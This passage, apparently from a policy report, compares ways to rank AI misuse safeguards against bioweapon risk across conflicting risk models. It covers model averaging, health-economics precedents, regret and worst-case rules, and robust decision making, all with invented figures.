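Break-even weights also show how much precision the developer needs. The panel members at the lower quartile and the median disagree by 20 percentage points, yet both should choose screening. The member at the upper quartile should choose query blocking, by a margin of 300 deaths a year. Given the evidence in the example, so should anyone who started with more than about 68% on novice uplift.

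### What to average

The developer should average the quantity it cares about, which here is deaths prevented for the same cost. Two other reasonable-looking averages can rank the safeguards differently.

If each safeguard's ranks are averaged across the risk models with equal weights, all three safeguards average 2, the same tie that came from treating each risk model's ranking as a vote. Yet at those weights screening prevents 450 more deaths a year than query blocking and 1,200 more than vetted access. With unequal weights, screening still averages 2, and one of the other safeguards always has a better average. A developer who averaged ranks would therefore never choose screening outright, even though it has the highest expected benefit at any weight between 17% and 62%.

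Averaging the percentage of harm removed can also misrank the safeguards. It treats 60% of 6,000 deaths as equal to 60% of 10,000, so it undervalues safeguards that work where there is more harm to prevent. At equal weights, the averages are 47.5% for screening, 37.5% for vetted access and 35% for query blocking. Screening still comes first, but vetted access and query blocking swap places. With average percentages, query blocking overtakes screening only when the weight on novice uplift reaches 73%, so the panel member at 69% would choose the wrong safeguard.

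The estimate from each risk model should also be a mean rather than a median. Righetti's published figures for deaths are medians, and the means are probably about four times as high. If the 10,000 deaths in the novice-uplift model were a median with a mean of 40,000, while the 6,000 in the expert-acceleration model was already a mean, correcting the mismatch would lower the weight at which query blocking starts to rank first from 62% to 29%. If only one risk model were used, the same mistake would not change the ranking.

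### The null model and routes that operate together

Under the null model, the safeguards have very little to prevent. If the developer gives it a weight of 50% and divides the rest equally between the other two models, the average benefit falls from 3,750 to 1,875 for screening, from 3,300 to 1,650 for query blocking, and from 2,550 to 1,275 for vetted access. All three halve, so their order stays the same.

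The weight on the null model can still determine whether any of the safeguards is worth funding. If the developer could prevent 1,000 deaths a year by spending the same money on something unrelated, screening would be a better use of the money only when the null model's weight was below 73%.

The ranking is reliable only if the benefits in the null model are close to zero. That is true of safeguards on an AI model, but screening also stops attackers who do not use AI. Suppose a government credits screening with preventing another 200 deaths a year for this reason, whichever risk model is right, and divides the weight outside the null model 70 to 30 in favour of novice uplift. With no weight on the null model, query blocking prevents an expected 4,380 deaths a year and screening 4,250. Screening ranks higher once the null model has more than about 39% of the weight.

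Novice uplift and expert acceleration could also both happen in full. The developer should then add each safeguard's benefits under the two models, which gives 6,600 deaths prevented a year for query blocking, 5,100 for vetted access and 7,500 for screening. These totals are twice the averages at equal weights, so the ranking is the same, with screening first.

A developer who thinks this is possible can include it as another risk model, which will pull the result towards the equal-weight ranking. For example, the panel member with 69% on novice uplift and 31% on expert acceleration prefers query blocking. If that person moved a quarter of the total weight to a risk model in which both routes operate, taking it proportionally from the other two, query blocking and screening would tie. With more than a quarter, screening would lead. Confidence that novices matter more is therefore not enough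 to justify query blocking if experts might also matter a lot.

### How health economists handle rival structures

Health economists have worked on this problem for at least two decades. A clinical trial might follow patients for three years, while the treatment's costs and benefits last for the rest of their lives. Whether a treatment is worth its price can therefore depend on a model of what happens after the trial ends, and several models may fit the trial data equally well.

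*Defining and characterising structural uncertainty in decision analytic models* (Bojke, Claxton and colleagues, 2006) reviewed how analysts working for Britain's health service dealt with uncertainty about a model's structure. Many calculated a result for each set of assumptions and left the decision-maker to judge which was most believable. The equivalent for safeguards is to present a separate ranking for each risk model. The review also found two formal methods, averaging the models and selecting the one that fitted or predicted best, and concluded that neither was appropriate.

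*Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* (Jackson, Thompson and Sharples, 2009) shows the case for averaging most clearly. It compares open surgery for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, with a newer repair from inside the blood vessel. Three effects on death rates were uncertain, such as whether patients who had the newer repair were more likely to die of heart disease or stroke in the second year. Including or leaving out each effect gave eight models.

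If the health service would pay £20,000 for an extra year of life in good health, the newer repair had a 1.1% chance of being worth its cost in the model with all three effects and a 52% chance in the model with none of them. The average over the eight models was either 6.9% or 35%, depending on how Jackson and colleagues used the data to weight them.

The lower figure came from weights based on Akaike's information criterion, which gives more weight to models expected to predict new data well. The higher one came from the Bayesian information criterion, which approximates the probability that a model is true and penalises extra parameters more heavily as the sample grows. Multiplying the published probabilities for the three effects gives the model that included all three a weight of 31% under the first method and 0.4% under the second. Jackson and colleagues preferred predictive weights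 because they considered illness and death too complicated for any of the eight models to be true.

However, the dispute over weights did not affect the decision. The averaged cost of an additional healthy year was about £93,000 with predictive weights and £25,000 with the others, both above the £20,000 limit.

Averaging did change the answer in their next study, *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* (Jackson, Sharples and Thompson, 2010), which compared implanted defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, with drug treatment. Under the original model, which assumed that patients' risk of death stopped rising at age 70, defibrillators had a 67% chance of being worth their cost. The chance was 6% under the best-fitting of nine alternatives, which let the risk keep changing with age. The average over all ten models was 23%. The cost of an additional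 healthy year rose from about £17,000 in the original model to £30,000 in the average, so a health service with a £20,000 limit would have paid for defibrillators based on the original model but not the average.

Jackson and colleagues also avoided trusting the best-fitting model too much. Converting its score directly into a weight would have given it more than 99%, but its advantage may have depended on a small number of deaths among patients over 80. They instead randomly reweighted the patient data many times and weighted each model by how often it scored best, which gave the leading model 66%. An AI developer should also be suspicious of a weight close to 100% that depends on a few people, as the weight first calculated from the Active Site trial did.

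The closest parallel to the choice between novice uplift and expert acceleration is a study of asthma treatments, because its rival models differed in which step of a chain the treatments affected. Price, Ades and Welton (2009) used data on four treatments from three trials in *Model Averaging in the Presence of Structural Uncertainty about Treatment Effects*. Patients in the models moved between states of health, and each model let the treatments change different movements. Averaging had little effect on which treatment was best. In a later journal paper of the same title, Price, Welton and colleagues concluded that the choice of structure can alter the treatment decision. The two findings are compatible because an analyst who picked a single structure could have chosen a different treatment from one who averaged over all of them.

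Price and colleagues also weakened one of the main objections to averaging, that it does not show what further evidence would settle the matter. Bojke, Claxton and Bravo Vergel (2006) raised this objection in *Using Expert Elicitation to Resolve Issues of Structural Uncertainty*. *Characterizing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models*, the journal version of the earlier review, went further and held that only a model with the uncertainty built in as a parameter could inform a decision to do more research. But Price and colleagues derived a formula for the value of perfect information in averaged models, which is how much better the decision would be on average if all the uncertainty disappeared. Averaging changed that value considerably, even where it did not change the choice of treatment.

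### Expanding one model to contain the alternatives

Supporters and critics of averaging later wrote *A Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Models* together (Jackson, Bojke and colleagues, 2011). It recommends starting with a single model that has extra parameters, so that each rival structure is a special case. Where data exist, the analyst averages the results with and without the extra parameter, weighted by predictive ability. If there are no data, experts can often supply a probability distribution for the parameter.

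The running example is easy to expand. Let f be the harm AI adds through novices, as a fraction of the 10,000 deaths in the novice-uplift model, and let g be the harm it adds through trained teams, as a fraction of the 6,000 in the expert-acceleration model. Then

deaths prevented = f × benefit in the novice-uplift model + g × benefit in the expert-acceleration model.

The novice-uplift model is the case where f is 1 and g is 0, and the expert-acceleration model is the reverse. In the null model f and g are both 0, and if both routes operate in full, they are both 1. The expanded model also covers the values in between, which the separate risk models leave out.

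Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a panel expects AI to add 4,000 deaths a year through novices and 1,800 through trained teams. Then f averages 0.4 and g averages 0.3. Screening prevents an expected 2,700 deaths a year, query blocking 2,580 and vetted access 1,680. The panel can produce this ranking without agreeing on a full distribution, because the expected benefit depends only on the averages of f and g. Screening prevents the most deaths whenever the ratio of f to g is between 0.2 and 1.6.

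This version also has the panel estimate the number of deaths that AI adds through each group, which is a better question. A specialist who thinks that novices and experts will both do some of the damage has no natural answer when asked for the probability that the novice-uplift model is right. Strong and colleagues similarly argue that models in general are abstractions that nobody can observe, so it is very hard to give them meaningful probabilities. The number of deaths is a fact about the world, though it is also very hard to estimate.

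*This Is What We Don't Know*, a paper about Bayesian networks (diagrams of variables joined by conditional probabilities), argues that structural uncertainty cannot be treated within a single network and that assessors should build alternative ones. The running example avoids this problem because its two risk models differ only in how much harm comes through each group. If one risk model had a step that the other lacked, such as an expert publishing a jailbreak for novices to use, a combined model would need more parameters, and the analyst would have to make a judgement about each. At some point it becomes easier to keep the models separate and average their results.

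### The case for several AI risk models

The argument for using many risk models has recently gained support in AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Krystal Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It describes an emerging consensus that the field should expect to need several risk models and should not treat this as a problem to be solved.

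The report gives two reasons for using several risk models. First, different questions call for different kinds of model. One built to show whether an AI system has crossed a threshold may not accurately represent the causal steps at which safeguards act. Second, when so much is uncertain, comparing models with different assumptions shows which conclusions depend on those assumptions. Analysts should be more confident where the models agree, and can learn from disagreements which assumption matters most. To show how the results could be combined, the report cites Bayesian model averaging, which is used in climate science, epidemiology and weather forecasting. In weather forecasting, it has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw collection of forecasts.

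Weather forecasters find out every day which of their models did well, so even a small difference in skill soon affects the weights. If one model makes the observed weather 1.2 times as probable as its rival does each day, even odds become about 95 to 1 after 25 days. Catastrophic misuse provides no such record, so the comparison with weather forecasting is weaker than it looks. Jackson and colleagues note that the disasters in question have not happened and that near misses are poorly documented. They list combining results from different risk models among the problems that still need research.

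They suggest checking parts of a risk model instead, for example by comparing its estimates with the results of uplift trials. This is worth doing, but Strong and colleagues explain why it does not replace a record of outcomes. If a health model is used to predict a drug's effect after ten years, data from the first two years can help an analyst choose between some of the model's assumptions, but cannot show whether the whole model is right. The models may also differ in parts that nobody has tested. The Active Site trial has the same limitation because it tested only laboratory work.

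The weights given to the models of AI misuse will therefore depend mostly on judgement. Averaging is still legitimate, and the 2009 aneurysm paper allows weights based only on prior beliefs when data cannot decide between assumptions. But the good results in weather forecasting are not evidence that such weights will work well, because forecasters can correct their weights, which an AI developer mostly can't do. Averaging has the more modest advantage here of making the developer state how likely each risk model is and act consistently with those probabilities. It also lets other people see which weight the decision depends on.

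In the workshop report, Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on the order of interventions may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy, and that lower-bound or directional estimates may be good enough for setting priorities among safeguards. Both points are right when the models agree on the order, but when they disagree, as in the running example, the ranking depends partly on the amounts of harm.

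Suppose the 6,000 deaths in the expert-acceleration model were a lower bound and the true figure were 12,000, while the novice estimate was accurate. Query blocking would then need a weight of 76% instead of 62% on novice uplift to beat screening, and the panel member who gives it 69% would switch to screening. Lower bounds are safe to average only if every risk model understates the harm by about the same factor. That seems unlikely here, because some risk models leave out state programmes and large groups.

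### When none of the risk models is true

The updating formula assumes that one of the risk models is true. As evidence accumulates, the weight on the true model approaches 100%. If none is true, most of the weight can still go to a single model that is only the least wrong of the set.

An invented cyber example shows how misleading this can be. One risk model predicts that unskilled attackers cause 80% of serious incidents, and its rival predicts 20%. Investigators then examine 100 incidents and find that unskilled attackers caused 55 of them. The likelihood ratio is

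(0.8⁵⁵ × 0.2⁴⁵) ÷ (0.2⁵⁵ × 0.8⁴⁵) = 4¹⁰ ≈ 1,000,000.

If the two models start with equal weights, Bayesian model averaging would put almost all the weight on the one that predicts 80%. The averaged prediction would then be 80%, even though the investigators have just found 55%. Keeping the weights equal would have given a much closer prediction.

Stacking avoids this problem. It chooses the weights that make the combined prediction as accurate as possible on data held back from the fitting, without having to determine which model is true. In this example it would give about 58% of the weight to the first model and 42% to the second, since 0.58 × 80% + 0.42 × 20% is about 55%. Both health studies by Christopher Jackson and his colleagues mention stacking as an alternative to the weights they used.

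Stacking also depends on outcome data, because it has no other way to set the weights. It might work for common kinds of cyberattack, if investigators could correct for the cases that companies don't detect or don't publish. For biological catastrophes, there is no outcome data to fit the weights to.

Strong and colleagues developed a method for situations like this that needs neither outcome data nor a set of rival models. The analyst asks whether each step in a single model would produce a correct output if given correct inputs. If not, the analyst adds an error term, called a discrepancy, with a range that reflects how wrong the step could be.

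They tried this on a model of whether doctors should prescribe exercise, which counted the effects on heart disease, stroke and diabetes. They added 48 discrepancy terms, and in most cases judged that a typical error would be about 5% of the quantity concerned. The chance that prescribing exercise was worth its cost fell from 77% to 66%. The average net benefit stayed at £247 per person, because they assumed each error was equally likely to be upwards or downwards.

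They then used the discrepancy terms to find which errors mattered most. Nearly all of the important ones were in the calculation of how many people would develop each disease. This calculation assumed that the share of people who took up exercise and kept it up would stay constant, so they rebuilt it to let people drop out each year. The discrepancy terms had not moved the average benefit, but this structural change lowered it to £71 and lowered the chance that the scheme was worth its cost to 59%.

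The same is likely to be true of AI risk models. Errors that could go either way would usually change each safeguard's expected benefit very little, so the ranking would stay about the same. But leaving trained teams out of a novice-uplift model can only understate the harm. An analyst who started with that model and added a term for the missing teams would rank query blocking first if the term averaged less than 3,750 deaths a year, and screening first if it averaged more. This produces the same expanded model as before, but the analyst builds it by asking what one risk model omits instead of listing its rivals.

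### Near-duplicate models

Splitting one risk model into several versions can distort an average as well as a table of rankings. Suppose the developer gives equal weight to one novice-uplift model and one expert-acceleration model, and screening leads. A colleague then contributes a second novice-uplift model with slightly different numbers, and the developer gives each of the three models a third of the weight. Novice uplift now has two-thirds of the total, above the break-even weight of 62%, so query blocking moves ahead of screening by 4,200 deaths to 4,000.

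This effect can be large with real models. In the defibrillator study, four of the ten models put the chance that defibrillators were worth their cost between 67% and 69%, because three of them were small variations on the fourth, the original model. A simple average of all ten would have been about 37%, and removing the three variations lowers it to 23%. Jackson and colleagues' own weights were less sensitive to near-copies, because they depended on how often each model was the best, and adding a near-copy mostly reduces how often the models it resembles are the best.

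Without data to do this, the developer can divide the weight in stages. The panel first decides how much weight novice uplift deserves as a whole, then divides that amount among its versions. Adding another version makes each share smaller but leaves the total unchanged. In the aneurysm paper, Jackson and colleagues cite the statistician Draper's related advice to choose plausible models that lead to different predictions, since there is little point in averaging several with similar predictions.

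Duplication is harder to spot when the models come from different organisations. Two teams may publish separate risk models that rely on the same trial, experts or estimate of how many people want to cause an epidemic. The models then agree partly because they share these inputs.

But some variations that look minor are real alternatives, and the developer should keep them. Suppose a third of the weight on novice uplift belongs to a version in which an expert publishes a jailbreak, so that query blocking removes only 20% of the harm from novices instead of 60%. The total harm and the people responsible for it stay the same, but query blocking's average benefit across the novice-uplift versions falls from 6,000 to about 4,670, barely above screening's 4,500. Query blocking would now rank first only if novice uplift had a total weight of at least about 94%.

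## Choosing without trusted model weights

In the running example, screening has the highest average benefit only if the weight on novice uplift is between 17% and 62%, and the invented panel disagreed about whether it falls in that range. A developer who does not trust any weight can still use the benefits calculated in each risk model, but needs a rule for comparing a safeguard that does very well in one model with another that does fairly well in both.

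Rules of this kind go back at least to the statistician Abraham Wald. When nobody knows how probable the different possibilities are, Wald's rule is to choose the option whose worst result is the least bad (Barlevy 2010, *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*). The worst result can be defined in several ways, and different definitions can lead to different choices of safeguard.

### Four rules applied to the running example

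The developer could choose the safeguard with the largest guaranteed benefit, which is the number of deaths it prevents in the risk model where it prevents the fewest. Or it could subtract the deaths prevented from the deaths AI adds in each model, and choose the safeguard that leaves the fewest deaths in the worst case. It could also minimise maximum regret, where a safeguard's regret in a given model is how many fewer deaths it prevents than the best safeguard in that model. Finally, it could set a floor, such as 2,500 deaths prevented a year, and reject any safeguard that falls below it in either model.

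| Safeguard | Fewest deaths prevented | Most deaths remaining | Maximum regret | Meets the floor of 2,500? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query blocking | 600 | 5,400 | 3,000 | No |
| Vetted access | 1,500 | 8,500 | 4,500 | No |
| Synthesis screening | 3,000 | 5,500 | 1,500 | Yes |

Screening ranks first under every rule except the one based on deaths remaining, where query blocking narrowly wins. Screening's maximum regret of 1,500 comes from the novice-uplift model, in which query blocking ranks first.

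The floor singles out one safeguard here partly because of its level. Any floor above 1,500 and no higher than 3,000 leaves only screening. At 1,500 or lower, vetted access also qualifies, and above 3,000 nothing does. The developer therefore needs a reason from outside the table for the number it picks, such as a regulator's target. Otherwise it could choose a floor to suit the safeguard it already wanted.

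### Preventing the most or leaving the least

Choosing a safeguard by guaranteed benefit can lead to a different choice than choosing by deaths remaining, because AI adds 10,000 deaths in the novice-uplift model and only 6,000 in the expert-acceleration model. If AI added the same number of deaths in both models, the two criteria would always lead to the same choice, since each extra death prevented would mean one fewer remaining from the same total.

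Screening prevents fewer deaths in the expert-acceleration model than in any other, but that model also has the fewest deaths remaining after screening. The most deaths remain in the novice-uplift model, where screening prevents more deaths but the total without it is much larger. Query blocking does little against trained teams, but they cause less harm even without it. It prevents the most deaths in the model where AI adds the most deaths.

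Query blocking leads screening by only 100 deaths. If AI added 6,200 deaths through trained teams instead of 6,000, query blocking would leave 5,580 of them and screening would become the better choice. Nobody could estimate the harm from trained teams to within 200 deaths, so the developer should treat this result as a tie.

Ranking options by regret and by worst-case result can also give the same answer. Barlevy describes a puzzle in which a hiker wakes in a forest, knowing that a straight road lies exactly one mile away but not in which direction. Walking a mile and then following a circle around the starting point could take up to 7.28 miles, while the best path always reaches the road within about 6.40. Minimising regret leads to the same path, because the shortest possible walk is one mile wherever the road is. Safeguards are different, since the best available result varies from one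 risk model to another. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* warns that people confuse the two approaches, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases.

A rule based on the worst outcome can also make evidence useless. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, gives the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1 unit. Using it gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Suppose the owner has a free test that is wrong 1% of the time. If the ladder is defective, an owner who trusts the test loses 1.09 units on average, slightly more than the certain loss of 1 from replacing it. Someone who cares only about the worst case will therefore replace the ladder whatever the test shows. Minimising regret avoids this, because trusting the test has a maximum regret of 0.09 units, while replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2.

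The same could happen with safeguards. Suppose AI added more than 13,500 deaths a year by helping novices, and the percentages in the running example stayed the same. Query blocking would then leave more deaths in the novice-uplift model than in any other model, and no other safeguard could leave fewer deaths in that model. A developer who minimised the worst remaining harm would therefore choose query blocking however strongly the evidence pointed to trained teams, unless the evidence completely ruled out the novice-uplift model.

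### How regret depends on the options

Savage, who called regret "loss", thought nobody could defend minimising maximum regret in every case. He found the rule most acceptable when the smallest maximum regret is low compared with the possible losses from the other options. Someone who recommends a different option then has to explain why the larger possible loss is worth risking. Screening's maximum regret is 1,500 deaths a year, half that of query blocking and a third that of vetted access. This is a reasonable argument for screening, though the possible loss is still large.

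When the developer chooses by regret, adding an option that it does not choose can change its choice among the others. Savage credits the statistician Herman Chernoff with pointing out this odd weakness. In an invented case, the developer could remove all biology answers from the public version of its AI model for the same cost. This would prevent 9,000 deaths in the novice-uplift model and none in the expert-acceleration model, because trained teams would keep their access through research accounts.

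| Option | Regret, novice-uplift model | Regret, expert-acceleration model | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query blocking | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Vetted access | 7,500 | 0 | 7,500 |
| Synthesis screening | 4,500 | 600 | 4,500 |
| Removing biology answers | 0 | 3,600 | 3,600 |

Query blocking now has the smallest maximum regret, although neither query blocking nor screening has changed. The new option raised the best result in the novice-uplift model, which is what regret is measured against, and screening was already weaker in that model. Someone who wanted query blocking could therefore get it by proposing an extreme measure that nobody intended to adopt. The developer should include only options it would consider adopting, and check whether removing any of them changes the result. Averaging does not have this problem, because each safeguard's average doesn't depend on the other options.

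Savage also adapted regret to groups whose members share the same values but disagree about probabilities, as a jury might. Each member uses their own probabilities to calculate each option's shortfall, which is how much worse it is than the option they think best. The group then chooses the option with the smallest maximum shortfall across members. In the running example, screening has a shortfall of 300 deaths a year for the panel member who gives novice uplift a probability of 69%, and none for the members at 33% and 53%. Query blocking has a shortfall of 1,100 for the member at 33%, and vetted access has a shortfall of about 2,190 for the member at 69%, so the group should choose screening.

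This method lets a panel act without agreeing on a weight, but Savage called it "flagrantly undemocratic" because it ignores how many people hold each opinion. If one specialist gave novice uplift 33%, the result would be the same whether one or 20 others gave it 69%. Members could also exaggerate their views to influence the choice. The developer can reduce both problems by collecting weights before telling the panel which safeguards it is considering, and by reporting how many members held each view.

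### Adding the null model and an unlikely disaster

If the developer includes the null model, in which there is almost nothing to prevent, every safeguard's guaranteed benefit falls to about zero, so this measure no longer distinguishes the safeguards. None of them meets the floor of 2,500. Regret is unchanged as long as the safeguards cost the same, because none falls short of the best when all of them prevent nothing.

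If screening cost more than the other safeguards, its regret in every risk model, including the null model, would include the good that the extra money could have done elsewhere. Screening would still have the smallest maximum regret as long as that money could have prevented fewer than 1,500 deaths a year.

The developer can also set the floor as a share of the best available result, so that it requires nothing in the null model, where there are no deaths to prevent. Screening prevents 75% as many deaths as the best safeguard in the novice-uplift model and 83% as many in the expert-acceleration model. Query blocking prevents only 17% as many in the expert-acceleration model, and vetted access only 25% as many in the novice-uplift model. A floor of 70% would therefore rule out every safeguard except screening.

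Suppose the developer also has the unrelated option from the averaging example, which prevents 1,000 deaths a year in every model. With the null model included, that option has the largest guaranteed benefit, because the safeguards prevent no deaths in that model. However, it would prevent 5,000 fewer deaths than query blocking if the novice-uplift model were right, so screening still has the smallest maximum regret. A developer who considered only guaranteed benefit would never fund a safeguard while there was any chance that AI adds no harm.

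An unlikely but terrible scenario can distort the choice in a different way. In an invented state-programme model, AI adds 50,000 deaths a year through government weapons programmes. Vetted access prevents 2,500 of them, screening 1,000 and query blocking none. Adding this model makes vetted access the best choice by both guaranteed benefit and deaths remaining, even if everyone gives the model only a 1% chance of being right. Yet screening still has by far the highest average benefit when this model gets a 1% weight and the other 99% is divided among the other models as the median panel member would divide it.

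Brock, Durlauf and West make this objection to worst-case rules in general in *Policy Evaluation in Uncertain Economic Environments* (2003). They think such rules suit an analyst who trusts one central model and wants protection against small errors in it. When the candidate models are very different, one with an arbitrarily low probability can determine the policy. The objection applies here because novice uplift and expert acceleration are very different models.

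Regret is less vulnerable because it ignores deaths that no safeguard could prevent. In the state-programme model, screening prevents 1,500 fewer deaths than vetted access. That regret is no larger than screening's regret in the novice-uplift model, so screening remains the best choice. But if vetted access could prevent 10,000 of the 50,000 deaths, screening's regret would rise to 9,000 and vetted access would have the smallest maximum regret.

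### Looking for the conditions in which a choice fails

All of these rules treat the numbers in each risk model as fixed. Robust decision making instead tests a plan under many combinations of assumptions to find those in which it fails. Lempert, Groves, Popper and Bankes (2006) set out a general version in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) explains that this approach and its relatives identify the scenarios in which a plan is vulnerable before anyone judges how likely those scenarios are. This order is the main difference between robust decision making and averaging.

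RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how researchers used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California. The agency planned to use 75% more groundwater and over six times as much recycled water by 2025. It was confident the plan would work if the climate stayed the same, but had not tested it against climate change.

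The researchers simulated the agency's water supply to 2040 under hundreds of combinations of weather, urban growth, groundwater conditions, costs and progress on its projects. They counted the plan as failing if supplying water and covering shortages would cost more than $3.75 billion, which was within 20% of the cost the agency expected if its assumptions held. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 scenarios where rainfall declined.

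High-cost failures were likely only if three things happened together: rainfall declined a lot, climate change greatly affected imported water, and less water seeped naturally into the local groundwater basin. This gave the agency specific conditions to watch for, which a single average cost would not have done.

The team then compared the plan with eight alternatives. If the agency made every proposed improvement immediately, almost no scenarios exceeded the cost limit. If it kept the original plan but added measures whenever its average supply reserves fell too low, the number of scenarios over the limit fell from nearly 120 to about 30. RAND did not recommend an option, because faster action could require too much staff time and political support. The case was also unusually easy in one respect, because the agency expected many local measures to be cheaper than imported water and early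 action would save money.

A developer could examine screening in the same way. Suppose the developer varies how much harm AI adds through trained teams and what share of that harm DNA suppliers stop, but still assumes that vetted access removes 60%. The developer counts screening as failing if it prevents at least 1,500 fewer deaths a year than vetted access. The table shows screening's regret in nine invented cases, all in the expert-acceleration model.

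| Harm AI adds through trained teams | Suppliers stop 30% | Suppliers stop 50% | Suppliers stop 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 900 | 300 | 0 |
| 6,000 | 1,800 | 600 | 0 |
| 12,000 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 0 |

Screening fails in two cases, both with weak suppliers and at least 6,000 added deaths. The total harm is very hard to measure, but the developer could pay for test orders to find out how often suppliers miss dangerous material. If AI adds 6,000 deaths, screening fails when suppliers stop 35% of the harm or less. The developer could fund screening now and plan to reconsider if tests suggest that the share suppliers stop is close to 35%.

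Specialists in AI and biology proposed something similar at a workshop in Paris in February 2025. They wanted specific, measurable indicators and "if–then" thresholds that would prompt action even when quantifying the whole risk was impractical (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, 2025).

The share of cases in which a safeguard fails depends on which cases the analyst includes, so it should not be read as a probability. Screening fails in two of the nine cases, but that does not mean it has a 22% chance of failing. If the developer added a column in which suppliers stopped only 20%, screening would fail in four cases out of 12, even though the real risk would be the same. Similarly, the water plan's 120 failures in 200 scenarios did not mean it had a 60% chance of failing, because RAND excluded scenarios in which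 rainfall stayed the same or increased. The pattern of failures is more useful than the count, provided the analyst has tried a wide enough range of assumptions.

### Keeping the weights but penalising spread

Some people will assign weights to risk models but do not want to rely on those weights as they would on the odds of a coin toss. A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg shows how common this attitude is. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. Brock and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants kept this preference even after reading an explanation of why it conflicts with maximising expected winnings.

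A simple way to reflect this attitude is to combine the average with the worst case. Brock and colleagues use the formula

(1 − e) × average loss + e × loss in the worst model,

where e runs from 0, for plain averaging, to 1, for looking only at the worst case. For safeguards, the loss is the number of deaths remaining. At the panel's median weight of 53%, screening leaves an average of 335 fewer deaths than query blocking but 100 more in the worst case. The developer would have to set e above about 0.77 before query blocking became the better choice.

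Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, offer a more gradual compromise that takes every model into account. The value of an option is

E<sub>μ</sub>[φ(E<sub>π</sub>[u])].

Here u is how good an outcome is, and E<sub>π</sub>[u] is its expected value if one particular risk model is right. The function φ adjusts that value, and E<sub>μ</sub> averages the adjusted values using the model weights μ. For safeguards, u can be the number of deaths remaining with a minus sign, which gives

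value = sum over risk models of (model weight × φ(−expected deaths remaining)).

If φ is a straight line, the formula ranks the safeguards in the same order as averaging. If φ curves so that bad results count disproportionately, the formula penalises a safeguard whose results vary between models. Klibanoff and colleagues also derive the special case φ(x) = −(1/α)e<sup>−αx</sup>, where α measures aversion to doubt about which model is right. As α approaches infinity, the formula approaches the worst-case rule.

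The next table uses this special case with a weight of 53% on novice uplift. Each score is the number of deaths that, if certain to remain in both models, the developer would consider as bad as the safeguard's uncertain result, so a lower score is better.

| Safeguard | No aversion (plain average) | α = 0.0005 | α = 0.001 | Infinite aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query blocking | 4,660 | 4,780 | 4,890 | 5,400 |
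| Vetted access | 5,630 | 7,310 | 7,870 | 8,500 |
| Synthesis screening | 4,320 | 4,680 | 4,930 | 5,500 |

Query blocking gains on screening as aversion increases because the deaths remaining under it vary less between the two models, from 4,000 to 5,400, compared with 3,000 to 5,500 under screening. The number of deaths prevented varies much more for query blocking, so more aversion would favour screening if the developer put deaths prevented into the formula instead. Deaths prevented reflect how well the developer's own spending performed, so deaths remaining are the better measure if it cares about how many people die.

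Query blocking overtakes screening when α is about 0.0008. At that value, one more death counts about 2.2 times as much in a model where 5,000 deaths remain as in one where 4,000 do. This is hard to justify, since each death is equally bad for the person who dies. A developer could have other reasons to fear the larger total, such as hospitals being unable to cope, but it should include those effects in the risk model rather than in α.

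The formula's main advantage is that it separates beliefs from attitudes. If two directors choose different safeguards, they can find out whether they disagree about the weight on novice uplift or about how cautious to be. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that with a worst-case rule over a set of possible probabilities, a wider set could mean either less information or more caution. The formula's disadvantage is that the developer now has to choose both the weights and α.

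A policy whose results vary little across models can still do worse than an alternative in every one of them. In *Model Uncertainty and Policy Evaluation*, Brock, Durlauf and West (2004) compared two rules for setting interest rates. The Taylor rule uses inflation and economic output, and its estimated results varied little across models. The second rule also used the previous interest rate, and its settings were the best for the most probable model. In one class of models, the second rule did better every time, so the Taylor rule's steadiness was no reason to prefer it. In the other class, the second rule usually did better but made the economy unstable in a few improbable models, so a cautious policymaker faces a trade-off only in that class.

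### Whether to use weights at all

Bayesians object that a choice made without stated weights still implies some. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), Sims, an economist, argues that people who follow a procedure may never notice that it implies beliefs they would firmly reject if someone spelled them out. In the running example, query blocking leaves the fewest deaths in the worst case, but it has the highest average benefit only if novice uplift has a weight of at least 62%. A developer who chose it by the worst-case rule would be acting as if it gave novice uplift at least that weight, even if it thought the two models were equally likely.

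Regret can imply a weight too. Savage's full version of the rule allows the developer to choose by lottery. If the developer funded screening with a probability of 10/13 and query blocking with a probability of 3/13, its expected regret would be about 1,154 deaths in both models, lower than the maximum for any single safeguard. Leaving the choice to chance would be justified only if the developer gave novice uplift a weight of 8/13, at which the two safeguards break even. A developer could hardly defend such a lottery to the public, but the calculation shows that using regret does not avoid the question of weights.

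Choosing which models to include also weights them implicitly. Leaving a model out gives it zero weight, while including it can allow it to determine the result, as the state-programme model did. Near-duplicate models distort an average but don't affect a worst-case rule, because a copy adds no new worst case. But someone still has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include, which is a judgement about probability even if nobody writes down a number.

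Sims was especially concerned about lists that are too narrow. He criticised monetary policy studies for carefully varying the details of one model while making strong assumptions about larger questions, such as whether inflation affects long-run growth. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it tested query blocking against many success rates for novices but left out trained teams, and then called the choice robust.

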